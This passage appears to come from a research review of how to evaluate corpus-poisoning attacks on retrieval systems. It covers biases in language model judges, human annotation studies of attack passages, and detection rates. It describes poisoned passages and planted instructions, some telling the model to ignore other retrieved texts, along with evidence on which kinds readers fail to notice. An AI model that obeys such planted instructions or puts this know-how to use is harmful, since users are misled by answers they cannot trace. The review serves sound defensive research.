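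*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that a language model judge tended to agree with people less often about texts of middling fluency than about those at the ends of the scale. Two people rated the fluency of 100 machine-written texts from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating to 66% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.24 (another coefficient that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance), and settled their differences by discussion. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the agreed rating 73% of the time. It matched at least 78% of the time at the ends of the scale, but only 55% of the time for texts with a score of 3. Fluent passages with something slightly off, such as "a vibrant purple sea of natives", would tend to fall in that middle range.

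A language model judge can't be expected to agree closely with human annotators who disagree with each other. But annotators sometimes agree closely, as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 across 300 responses. In such cases, human inconsistency is unlikely to explain a judge's disagreement with the annotators.

### A taste for machine-written text

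Random disagreement averages out over enough passages, but a consistent preference for one kind of writing doesn't. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judge models preferred summaries written by language models to summaries written by people. The preference extended to summaries by other models, including smaller ones, and was stronger when the human and machine summaries shared less wording.

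This is a serious problem for research on poisoning because people wrote most of the benign passages in a collection of forum posts, while a language model wrote many of the poisoned passages in recent studies. A judge biased toward machine-written prose would rate the poisoned passages as more natural for that reason alone. Perplexity was misleading in the same direction on FiQA, where the poisoned documents scored as more ordinary than the real posts.

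A language model used as a judge may also favour text written by related models. OpenAI developed both the model that wrote the MIRAGE documents and the one that ranked them. The ranks show no clear sign of this bias, since the PARADOX documents, which came from a Meta model, ranked about as well. But the ranking included no human-written documents, so a general preference for machine-written prose wouldn't show up.

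Formatting also affects judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave judges and people the same 30 pairs of texts, with one text in plain prose and the other in markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The sample is small, but giving poisoned and benign passages the same formatting before a judge sees them is an easy precaution.

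The name on a text also affects the score a model gives it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports experiments that changed the author label but not the text. In one case, Claude scored a text 0.77 points higher under a rival model's name, and in another, Gemini scored one 0.28 points lower. The labels affected scores for both human-written and machine-written texts. A researcher who leaves in a byline or a filename that hints at the author is therefore partly measuring the effect of the name.

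### Calibrating a judge against readers

Researchers can correct some of these errors by having people rate part of the material. Suppose a study has 2,000 passages and the budget for people to rate 150. People and the judge rate the same 150, using the same question and scale. The sample should include benign passages and every kind of poisoned passage in the study. The researcher uses 120 to work out how the judge's scores relate to the human ones, and tests the result on the other 30. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used the same 80:20 split and found that even a small number of human labels improved on the judge's raw scores.

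The next step is to choose a way of converting one scale to the other. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes a range of options, from a simple shift and stretch to free-form curves, all of which leave the judge model itself unchanged. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching the mean and standard deviation:

calibrated score = human mean + (human SD ÷ judge SD) × (judge score − judge mean)

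If the judge's scores average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the human ratings average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, rescaling the judge's scores to match the human mean and standard deviation turns a 3.0 into 3.8 + (0.6/0.8) × (3.0 − 2.6), or 4.1.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a stepped line that can rise or stay flat but never fall as the judge's score goes up. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate line for each judge and dataset, which makes sense given how much judges differ. Because the line never falls, a stilted passage that the judge scores above a natural one will still score higher after calibration or, at best, the same.

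Lyu and Thompson found that isotonic regression reduced the average error of nearly all their judges to 0.003 points or less. Yet the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of that variation is noise, since only one worker rated each answer. But giving every answer the workers' average score would also remove the average error, without using a judge. A study therefore also needs to report the typical error on single passages and compare it with that simple baseline.

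The calibration also has to suit the figure that the study reports. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated average scores and then applied the cut-off of 7, the share of acceptable answers was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 points or less.

For a yes/no judge, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the human-labelled sample to estimate two rates: how often the judge says yes when people do (sensitivity) and how often it says no when people do (specificity). The standard correction is then:

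human flag rate = (judge's flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90% that flags 20% of passages implies that people would flag 25%.

A calibration may not carry over to new material. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a statistical correction on the output of six text generators, all with human labels. The correction beat every alternative, including combinations of judges, when it was fitted on two or more of the labelled sets. When it was fitted on none, its largest error was 15.8%, worse than that of the best single judge.

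Even a well-fitted conversion can mislead if the study reports only one overall error. Suppose that after calibration the judge still rates machine-written poisoned passages half a point too high and human-written benign passages half a point too low. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the comparison between poisoned and benign text is off by a full point. The study has to report the error separately for benign passages and for each kind of poisoned passage.

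## Rating studies with human annotators

Researchers need human ratings to calibrate a judge model and to support any claim about how a passage looks to people. Most poisoning papers that collect these ratings follow a procedure from research on manipulated search results. The procedure is cheap and easy to repeat, but small choices in the set-up can change the scores greatly.

### The standard procedure

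A typical study has six steps:

1. The researchers choose some queries and collect the altered or poisoned texts that each attack produced for them.
2. They add benign texts, usually the unaltered originals.
3. They shuffle everything and hide the labels.
4. Annotators rate the fluency or grammar of each text from 1 to 5.
5. Annotators judge whether someone has attacked the text, with 0 for "attacked" and 1 for "not attacked".
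6. The researchers average the answers for each kind of text.

Papers often call the average from step 5 "imperceptibility". A value of 0.80 means that 80% of the judgements were "not attacked", but readers can't tell from it how many passages no annotator suspected. Suppose three annotators judge ten altered passages and 24 of the 30 judgements are "not attacked". The other six judgements could all concern the same two passages, leaving eight that nobody suspected, or they could be spread over six passages, leaving only four.

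The fluency scale also needs a carefully worded description for each number. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) includes a scale that annotators used to rate machine-written documents unrelated to poisoning. A 1 means "Text is forced", 2 "Noticeably awkward", 3 "Minor issues", 4 "Language flows well" and 5 "Perfectly polished". The question is about naturalness, but the descriptions are about polish, so the visitor's clumsy review of Carrow Point would score low.

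### One attack in four evaluations

Later studies followed the design that Wu and colleagues used in 2022 to evaluate PRADA, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They took nine web documents for each of 40 queries, or 360 documents. They then made two altered versions of each, one with PRADA and one with an old spam technique that overwrites part of the text with words from the query. Three annotators assessed the resulting 1,080 documents.

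The PRADA versions averaged 3.23 for grammar, close to the originals' 3.50, while the spam versions averaged 1.69. Annotators answered "not attacked" in 88% of judgements on the originals, 85% on the PRADA versions and 6% on the spam.

The annotators also compared the altered versions with the originals. They gave a 2 if the meaning was completely consistent, a 1 if they could still understand the original information, and a 0 if the altered text was no longer relevant to it. PRADA averaged 1.37, so at least 31% of its ratings were below 2. An automatic comparison of whole documents had measured 95% similarity between the altered versions and the originals, which means the annotators noticed changes of meaning that hardly affected the automatic score.

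At the collection's average of 1,129 words per document, 1,080 documents contain about 1.2 million words, which would take about 80 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If annotators skimmed, they would have missed many of the replaced words, and the 85% would partly reflect how carefully they read.

A 2023 evaluation of MCARA, another attack that replaces words, used five annotators and only 32 documents per method. The originals averaged 4.32 for fluency, MCARA's texts 3.81 and PRADA's 3.10, while two cruder methods scored close to 2. All seven kinds of text ranked in the same order by fluency as by GPT-2 perplexity. This is stronger evidence that perplexity tracks human fluency ratings than Qian's comparison of four kinds of text, because several of the seven were fairly close in quality.

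PRADA did much worse here than in its own evaluation, with 62% of judgements "not attacked" instead of 85%. Both evaluations used documents from the same collection, but here the attack had to promote documents that started much further down the search results. The annotators also had far fewer documents to judge and may have read them more carefully.

Two other evaluations used short passages, which average 58 words in this collection. One, also from 2023, tested IDEM, an attack that adds a sentence. The annotators were computer science graduate students who knew how ranking attacks work. The other, from 2024, tested EMPRA and had two annotators who saw 32 passages in their original form and in versions produced by seven attacks.

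The fluency scores from EMPRA's annotators are hard to trust. All eight kinds of text averaged between 3.33 and 3.72. The original passages scored 3.59 and Brittle-BERT's scored 3.36, only slightly lower, even though one Brittle-BERT passage begins "aanatnat anyone canva taking 167". Passages that GPT-4 had rewritten scored highest, although their perplexity was clearly higher than that of the originals. EMPRA's own passages had almost the same perplexity as the originals but scored lower for fluency. Unlike in the MCARA evaluation, then, the human ratings did not agree with perplexity.

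All four evaluations included PRADA, so its results can be compared across different set-ups. The last two columns give the share of judgements that were "not attacked".

| Evaluation | Annotators per text | Text | Originals | PRADA versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, 2022 | 3 | Web documents | 88% | 85% |
| MCARA, 2023 | 5 | Web documents | 85% | 62% |
| IDEM, 2023 | 2 | Short passages | 69% | 45% |
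| EMPRA, 2024 | 2 | Short passages | 50% | 42% |

A small gap in ratings between altered and original text doesn't show that the altered text is natural, because the annotators may have been bad at telling them apart. In the EMPRA evaluation, annotators judged untouched passages to be manipulated half the time. PRADA's result is only eight points lower, yet one of its passages, on prenatal vitamins, includes the phrase "a variety of vitamins and metallurgical".

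Four of the seven attacks scored above the original passages, with GPT-4's rewrites highest at 64%. The annotators saw each passage with a search query and may have been responding to how well the two matched, so these scores don't show that the attacks make text more convincing than the originals. The originals came from low positions in the search results, some from the last five of 1,000, and many probably had little to do with the query. An attack that adds text about the query makes the passage look like a better match.

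### Papers without passage ratings

Some papers leave out human ratings of the passages. Chaturvedi and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Wei and colleagues used a language model to rate them instead.

A paper can also report a human evaluation in which nobody judges the passages. In *CamoDocs* (2026), three people recruited through Prolific assessed each of the system's answers. They saw the question, the correct answer, the attacker's answer and the system's output, and judged whether the output gave the correct answer and whether the attack had worked. A judge model agreed with them on 96% of the judgements about correct answers. This is good evidence that the model can mark answers, but it doesn't measure how natural or credible the planted documents seem to readers.

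### Replaced words and planted instructions

In *The Silent Saboteur*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people judge both the documents and the answers. They compared ReGENT, an attack that replaces a few words in a text, with two kinds of planted instruction. The plain kind tells the model what to answer, and the hijacking kind also tells it to ignore the other retrieved texts.

Three annotators judged only cases in which all three attacks had succeeded on the same question. Of these cases, 17 used factual questions and 49 used questions about controversial topics, where the attack tried to change the stance of the answer. The annotators rated the naturalness of each document from 1 to 5. They also scored the reasoning in the system's answer as 1 if it seemed natural and 0 if it was illogical or suspicious.

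| Questions | Attack | Document naturalness | Reasoning judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Replaced words | 4.49 | 90% |
| Factual | Plain instruction | 1.68 | 73% |
| Factual | Hijacking instruction | 1.50 | 35% |
| Stance | Replaced words | 4.22 | 97% |
| Stance | Plain instruction | 1.81 | 84% |
| Stance | Hijacking instruction | 1.17 | 60% |

The difference in document scores is very large, but the comparison favors ReGENT. For the factual questions, GPT-4o wrote the documents from scratch, including the wrong answer, and ReGENT then changed about 4% of the words, or about five words in a document of average length (110 words). The stance documents came from Britannica's collection of pro and con arguments, and ReGENT changed about 3% of their words. The scores of 4.49 and 4.22 therefore mostly reflect the quality of GPT-4o's and Britannica's prose.

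Song and colleagues mixed original texts in with the altered ones, but they report scores only for the three attacks. Without the originals' score, we can't tell how much the replaced words lowered the ratings. An average of 4.6 for the originals would mean the replacements did almost no harm, while 4.9 would mean readers noticed something.

The document scale also combines grammar with harmlessness. An instruction to a language model can be perfectly grammatical, so its low score of 1.17 may come entirely from the harmlessness part. This makes it hard to compare with fluency scores in other studies, where such a low score would mean garbled text.

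The reasoning scores are more informative. On stance questions, the plain instructions averaged 1.81 when rated as documents, yet annotators found the reasoning natural in 84% of judgements. A planted text that looks absurd can still lead to an answer that looks fine, and users who never open the source see only the answer. The hijacking instructions scored worse on reasoning, and Song and colleagues note that instruction attacks often led the system to cite inappropriate documents or openly expose the manipulation.

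Judging only shared successes ensures that all three attacks face the same questions, but it leaves out most of ReGENT's successes on factual questions. ReGENT succeeded on 45 out of 100, and only 17 cases qualified. The stance sample has 49 cases, more than the 47 successes that Song and colleagues report for ReGENT in their main stance test, so it may combine results from more than one language model.

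### Ten annotators and 600 documents

Qian's study includes benign documents for comparison and separates four qualities that other studies tend to merge. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 150 documents of each of four kinds, in random order. They scored fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Apparent plausibility means whether a passage looks factual to a reader, not whether its claim is true. Qian counted a document as flagged if the annotators' combined suspiciousness rating was 4 or more.

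| Text | Fluency | Coherence | Apparent plausibility | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign passages | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| Qian's fluent hybrids | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| Zou and colleagues' passages | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' word strings | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The percentages correspond to 11, 22, 85 and 125 documents out of 150. Annotators flagged the fluent hybrids twice as often as benign passages, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Qian rightly says that the study doesn't prove that the hybrids are indistinguishable from ordinary text.

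The average ratings support that caution, since the hybrids scored worse than benign passages on all four scales. The gap is smallest for fluency, at 0.49 points, and largest for apparent plausibility, at 0.67. Each hybrid ends with a model-written sentence that states the false claim, and this may have bothered readers more than the grammar did. The worse ratings would have been hard to predict from perplexity, which averaged 32.4 for the hybrids and 28.4 for benign passages.

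If Qian averaged the ratings for each document, the 11 flagged benign passages scored at least 4, and the other 139 must have averaged about 1.2 or less. In that case, most benign passages aroused almost no suspicion, while a few aroused a lot. The flagged passages may have been fragments that start or stop mid-sentence, which often happens when software splits Wikipedia into short passages. Reading them would show whether the annotators had noticed real faults or were reacting to how the corpus was split.

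Annotators did not flag 25 of the word strings. They presumably saw that these were nonsense, since fluency averaged 1.87, but nonsense can come from a failed web page conversion or a bad translation as well as from tampering.

Qian's GPT-4 filter flagged 14.2% of the hybrids, almost the same share as the annotators did. It flagged a larger share of the other two kinds of poisoned text. The filter and the annotators may have flagged different documents even where their totals are similar, so a document-by-document comparison would be much more useful to someone who wants to replace one with the other.

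### How the set-up changes the scores

People who work on language processing recognise an optimised word string and will readily call it an attack. A lay reader might give the string the same low fluency score but take it for a broken page. This expertise probably matters less on fluent text, because knowing about attacks doesn't help a reader check a fact such as the number of steps in a lighthouse. Someone who knows the subject or the site is more likely to spot an error. None of these studies gave the same passages to experts and lay readers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

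Asking whether someone has attacked a text also tells annotators that attacks are present. They may then treat every typo or odd line break as evidence. This raises suspicion of benign and poisoned texts alike, so the flag rate for poisoned texts means little without the rate for benign ones. In Wu and colleagues' study, 15% of judgements on PRADA documents were "attacked", compared with 12% of judgements on the originals. Much of the suspicion may have concerned flaws already in the originals. If an annotator flagged a PRADA document because of a typo in the original, the standard procedure would still count that as a successful detection. Asking annotators to mark the words that made them suspicious would solve this.

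Suspicion can affect the fluency scores too. Wei and colleagues instructed their judge model to ignore the content and whether the text is an attack. Studies could give human annotators the same instruction and collect fluency ratings before mentioning attacks.

The mix of texts also matters. Two thirds of the documents in Wu and colleagues' study were altered, compared with three quarters in Qian's and seven eighths in the EMPRA evaluation, so an annotator who always answered "attacked" would have been right in most cases. Qian's fluent hybrids might also have scored lower if the set had not included the word strings.

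Showing annotators the original changes their task. The false number of steps for Carrow Point is obvious beside the true entry, so annotators who compare the two versions before answering "attacked" or "not attacked" can answer from the difference alone. Comparison is the right way to test whether an attack has preserved a text's meaning, but readers normally have no original to consult, so it is a poor test of whether they would become suspicious.

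Some studies accidentally let annotators compare versions of the same passage. Wu and colleagues' annotators saw three versions of every document, and the EMPRA annotators saw eight versions of every passage. Someone who has already read seven versions knows which sentences recur and which are new. To avoid this, each annotator should see only one version of a passage, which requires more annotators.

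Passage length affects how easily readers notice an added sentence in two opposing ways. A 12-word sentence makes up about 17% of the text when added to a 58-word passage, but only 1% when added to a 1,129-word document. Readers are almost certain to read it in the short passage, where it will weigh heavily in a single overall rating, but they may never reach it in the long document. However, a short passage also gives readers less context for judging whether something is out of place. Ratings of 58-word passages are therefore a reasonable guide to what an administrator would notice in a list of retrieved passages, but a poor guide to what a user would notice on a full web page.

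The way researchers combine the ratings can matter more than any of this. Suppose three of five annotators give a document the highest possible suspiciousness score, 5, and the other two give it a 2. A cut-off of 4 would flag the document if researchers used the median (5), but not if they used the average (3.8).

The effect is even larger when different readers suspect different passages. Suppose each of ten readers has a 15% chance of suspecting any given passage, independently of the others. The individual flag rate is then 15%. About 80% of the passages will look suspicious to at least one reader, but almost none will look suspicious to a majority. Real readers agree more often, so the three rates would be closer together but still differ.

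Each figure suits a different situation. On a forum where anyone can report a post, one suspicious reader may be enough to expose a poisoned passage. A user who follows a citation reads alone, so the individual rate applies. Qian's combined ratings are closer to a panel's verdict and could miss a passage that a minority of readers found very suspicious. If researchers publish the individual ratings, others can calculate all three figures.

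## Whether readers notice tampering

When a reader judges whether someone has tampered with a passage, flagging an altered passage is a hit and accepting it is a miss. Flagging an untouched passage is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of altered passages that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untouched passages flagged.

### Short reviews with replaced words

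Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both rates in their survey of 378 adults. They ran nine attack programs on film reviews and Yelp reviews of local businesses, none longer than 50 words. Each program replaces words until a classifier mislabels a positive review as negative, or the reverse. The programs date from 2018 to 2021, so they predate passages written by current language models.

The survey drew on more than 3,000 original and altered texts. In the first part, each participant read ten reviews and judged whether a computer had altered each one, whether it was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, and how clear its meaning was on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants who answered "computer-altered" then marked the words they thought a program had changed. No participant saw two versions of the same review at this stage, which avoids the accidental comparisons in Wu and colleagues'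 study.

| Measure | Altered reviews | Original reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Called computer-altered | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Judged positive or negative as in the dataset | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Average clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Participants detected a majority of the altered reviews, but they also suspected more than a fifth of the originals. The detection rate ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the attack. The replaced words often changed what a review seemed to say (second row of the table). For two of the attacks, participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

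Many of these reviews were heavily altered, though. In more than a quarter of the judgements on altered texts, the program had replaced over 35% of the words. It had replaced 5% or less in only about 7% of them. PRADA, by comparison, replaces about 4% of words. Suspicion rose with the share of replaced words, so the 60% figure probably overstates how often people would notice a light edit.

Participants were worse at locating the changes. In the reviews they suspected, they found 45.28% of the changed words. In the second part of the survey, they saw four more altered reviews, were this time told exactly how many words had been changed, and found 52.38%. Picking words at random would have found a little under a quarter, roughly the average share of words changed. Participants therefore did about twice as well as guessing, even though they knew that every review in this part was altered.

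### Clarity and grammar

Unclear meaning was closely tied to suspicion. Participants called 86.8% of the altered reviews computer-altered when they gave them the lowest clarity score, and 25.5% when they gave them the highest. The second figure is only slightly above the 21.43% for originals, but that rate includes some unclear reviews, and clear originals alone presumably drew less suspicion. Still, participants seem to have suspected the altered reviews largely because they made poor sense.

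Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants were no more suspicious of texts they thought had grammar errors, and if anything were less so. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and participants suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews in the "yes" group and 73.0% in the "no" group. The paper takes "yes" to mean that the text had errors, but given the wording of the question, it should mean that the text had none.

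If someone reversed the answers by mistake, people were, unsurprisingly, more suspicious of the ungrammatical texts. A reversal would also explain two other oddities. Participants seemingly found fewer errors as a program replaced more words. The CLARE attack also had the highest share of texts with errors when participants read them without the originals, but the lowest share with added errors when they saw both versions. Across the nine attacks, these two measures have a correlation of about −0.9, although one would expect them to rise together. The survey answers are public, so this would be easy to check, but until someone does, the grammar finding is a poor basis for any argument.

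In the third part of the study, participants saw altered reviews next to their originals and said that the alteration had added grammar errors in 40.6% of cases. The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7% of the altered texts. Participants may have counted badly chosen words as grammar errors, which a grammar checker would not do. For example, "Gargantuan character interaction", from Morris and colleagues' film review, is grammatical, but many people would mark it as wrong.

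### Separating skill from a readiness to suspect

Two readers can differ in their hit rates because one is better at spotting alterations or because one is simply more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s, separates the two. It assumes that every text arouses some amount of suspicion in a reader, who flags the text if the amount passes a personal threshold. Altered texts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

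d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the survey, z(0.6033) is 0.26 and z(0.2143) is −0.79, so d′ is about 1.05. A reader who could not tell the texts apart would score 0. If the theory's assumptions hold, a reader who scores 1.05 and is shown one altered and one original review would find the altered one more suspicious about 77% of the time.

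*Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) uses an invented example to show why the threshold matters. A spiritualist and a sceptic listen for faint voices in radio noise. The spiritualist detects 92% of the voices and the sceptic 58%, but the spiritualist also hears voices in 48% of the noise-only clips, compared with 9% for the sceptic. Their d′ scores are 1.46 and 1.54, so the sceptic is slightly better at telling voices from noise.

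In the survey, participants with professional proficiency in English caught 64.6% of the altered reviews, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the first group as both more suspicious and more accurate. But they don't report false-alarm rates by proficiency level, so this group may have been more suspicious without being more accurate.

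Calculating d′ from everyone's answers combined can also understate how well individual readers detect tampering. Take two readers who each have a d′ of 2. One flags passages readily, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms, and the other flags them sparingly, with 50% hits and 2% false alarms. Their average rates, 74% and 26%, give a d′ of only about 1.3. The typical participant in the survey may therefore have been somewhat better at detecting tampering than the d′ of 1.05 suggests.

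Calculating a score for each participant would avoid this, but each participant judged only five altered and five original texts, which is very few. A participant who gets all ten right flags 100% of the altered texts and 0% of the originals, and z is infinite for both rates. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of texts of each kind, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of people guessing which teammates are AI. The perfect participant then has rates of 5.5/6 and 0.5/6 and a d′ of about 2.8, the highest score possible in the survey.

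Qian's 600-document study allows the same calculation for poisoned passages. Annotators flagged 7.3% of the benign passages, which is the false-alarm rate. They flagged 83.3% of Zhong and colleagues' word strings (a d′ of about 2.4), 56.7% of Zou and colleagues' passages (about 1.6) and 14.7% of Qian's fluent hybrids (about 0.4). With 150 documents of each kind, the d′ for the hybrids could plausibly be anything from almost 0 to about 0.8.

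Qian combined the annotators' ratings to get these scores. Combining ratings cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single annotator might do worse. The two studies differ in readers, texts and method of counting, so the figures 0.4 and 1.05 don't show that Qian's hybrids are harder to spot than reviews with replaced words.

### When poisoned passages are rare

Flags were fairly reliable in the first part of the survey because half the reviews were altered. About 74% of the texts that participants flagged had been altered. Poisoned passages are usually much rarer in a corpus, so flags would be less reliable there even if readers were just as skilled.

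Suppose a panel like Qian's checks 10,000 passages, 100 of which are fluent hybrids. At flag rates of 14.7% for hybrids and 7.3% for benign passages, it would flag about 15 hybrids and 723 benign passages, so only about 2% of the flags would be right. If the panel instead checked 1,000 passages that a system had retrieved, and 1 in 5 of these was a hybrid, it would flag about 29 hybrids and 58 benign passages, so about a third of the flags would be right.

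Comparing flag rates gives these results more quickly. Readers flag hybrids at twice the rate of benign passages, so a flag doubles the odds that a passage is poisoned, whatever the odds were before. Odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99, and odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4. If hybrids were as rare as the passages Zhong and colleagues inserted, which made up less than 0.02% of the corpus, at most about one flag in 2,500 would be correct.

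Even when tampering is obvious, most of the passages readers flag can be benign if tampered passages are rare. The panel flagged the word strings about eleven times as often as benign passages, but if 1 in 100 passages were word strings, only about one flag in ten would be right. An administrator with limited time would do better to have people check the passages the system retrieves for important questions than a random sample of the corpus.

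All of this assumes that readers keep flagging at the same rates when poisoned passages become rare, but research on visual search suggests that they would flag less. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of the targets when half the trials contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. False alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. The d′ scores are about 2.3 and 2.4, so people could tell targets from non-targets about equally well in both conditions, but were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

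*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this caution as the general finding when targets are rare, and adds that people look at fewer objects before giving up. Readers of passages might likewise skim more and demand stronger evidence. False alarms would then fall, making flags more reliable than the calculation suggests, but more poisoned passages would get through.

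Something similar happens with news, although reading is a different task from searching an image. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports experiments in which people saw a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever kind was less common. The participants were judging truth rather than tampering, but the result suggests that people used to an honest corpus would be especially prone to accept the occasional false passage. Annotation studies in which most passages are poisoned can't show this.

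### Machine-written is not the same as tampered with

The survey's two options, "written by a human" and "computer-altered", don't fit the views of a reader who thinks that a person tampered with the text, or that a language model wrote all of it honestly. The difference between tampering and machine writing mattered less in 2023 than it does now. Whoever changed the number of steps in the Carrow Point lighthouse could have typed 212 by hand, so the entry would contain tampering but no machine-written text. If the encyclopedia's editor had a language model draft an accurate entry, the text would be machine-written without any tampering.

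In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked participants to rate news fragments on two separate sliders, one for whether a machine or a human seemed to have written the fragment and one for whether it seemed fake or legitimate. They found no significant difference between the source ratings of machine-written and human-written fragments, and concluded that people cannot tell them apart.

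The design is good, but the evidence for that conclusion is weak. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so only roughly 46 of the 2,318 judgements were of human-written ones. The numbers are also inconsistent, because 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants is about two each, yet the paper says everyone judged at least five. It also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 fragments, as people increasingly answered "fake". If that finding is right, it matters for any study with long rating sessions, because tired readers would flag more benign passages too.

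Other studies mostly find that people are bad at recognising machine-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, and only 2 of their 24 results on text were clearly better than chance. This count slightly understates how well readers did, because Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each one judged. For example, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course spotted machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result doesn't count as clearly better than chance.

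In a small experiment, 21 women chatted with a partner that could be a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. But *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a warning about machine-written text left accuracy about the same and made people trust all the texts less.

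### Readers who know the style

Some people are very good at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by language models. Each machine-written article had the same title and subtitle as a human-written one, so readers couldn't use the topic to tell them apart.

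In the first batch of 60 articles, four annotators who didn't use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the others, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five annotators who often used the models for writing or editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 3%, for a d′ of about 3.3. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39.

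Without training or feedback, the five frequent users misjudged only one of the 300 articles by majority vote. But Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the first, who had done almost perfectly, so the study shows that such readers exist but not how common they are. One of the five, who had caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in every earlier batch, caught only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study. This annotator had relied too much on an informal style as a sign of a human author.

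The frequent users knew which words the models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and recognised stock sentence patterns and vaguely optimistic endings. The other group suspected any unusual word and took a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing, although most of Wikipedia is neutral in tone too. A frequent user would probably have noticed Zou and colleagues' phrase "vibrant purple sea of natives". That reader would then know that a language model had likely written the passage, but would still not know that the Dutch wear orange, not purple, on King's Day.

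Outside experiments, few readers raise the question of whether a machine wrote a text. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) looked at 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestsellers three stars or fewer and found allegations of AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, perhaps because more of those books are machine-written or because the subject makes readers think of the possibility. Dibia doesn't know who wrote the books, so hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated.

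Many of these reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others had specific evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses in the text or an author who didn't appear to exist. The second kind of complaint is far more useful to someone checking a corpus, because a nonexistent author is a reason to distrust a passage whether a person or a model wrote it.

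### When honest text is machine-written too

Software can now identify machine-written text much more reliably than most people can. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general-purpose language models on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents. It would detect model-written poisoned passages almost perfectly if attackers were the only people using language models.

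Many honest people also use AI to write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The figure was 11.6% for the most central sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% for the least connected ones, such as small business sites.

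Consider again 10,000 passages of which 100 are poisoned, and assume that a language model wrote all 100. A detector as good as Gemini 4 Carbon would flag 97 of them. If people had written all the benign passages, it would also flag about one of those, and 99% of its flags would point to a poisoned passage. If language models had written 24% of the benign passages, it would flag about 2,300 of those as well, and only 4% of its flags would point to a poisoned one. The detector would be just as accurate about authorship in both cases. (The 24% is a share of pages that contain some AI text, so the share of passages is probably lower. At 11.6%, about 8% of the flags would be right.)

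Light editing by a language model also makes AI-text detectors less useful for finding tampering. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after a language model had lightly edited human-written abstracts, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Those flags may be fair if the goal is to detect any use of a model, but a researcher who has a model tidy up an abstract isn't tampering with it. Detectors also have no machine-written prose to find when an attacker changes one number by hand.

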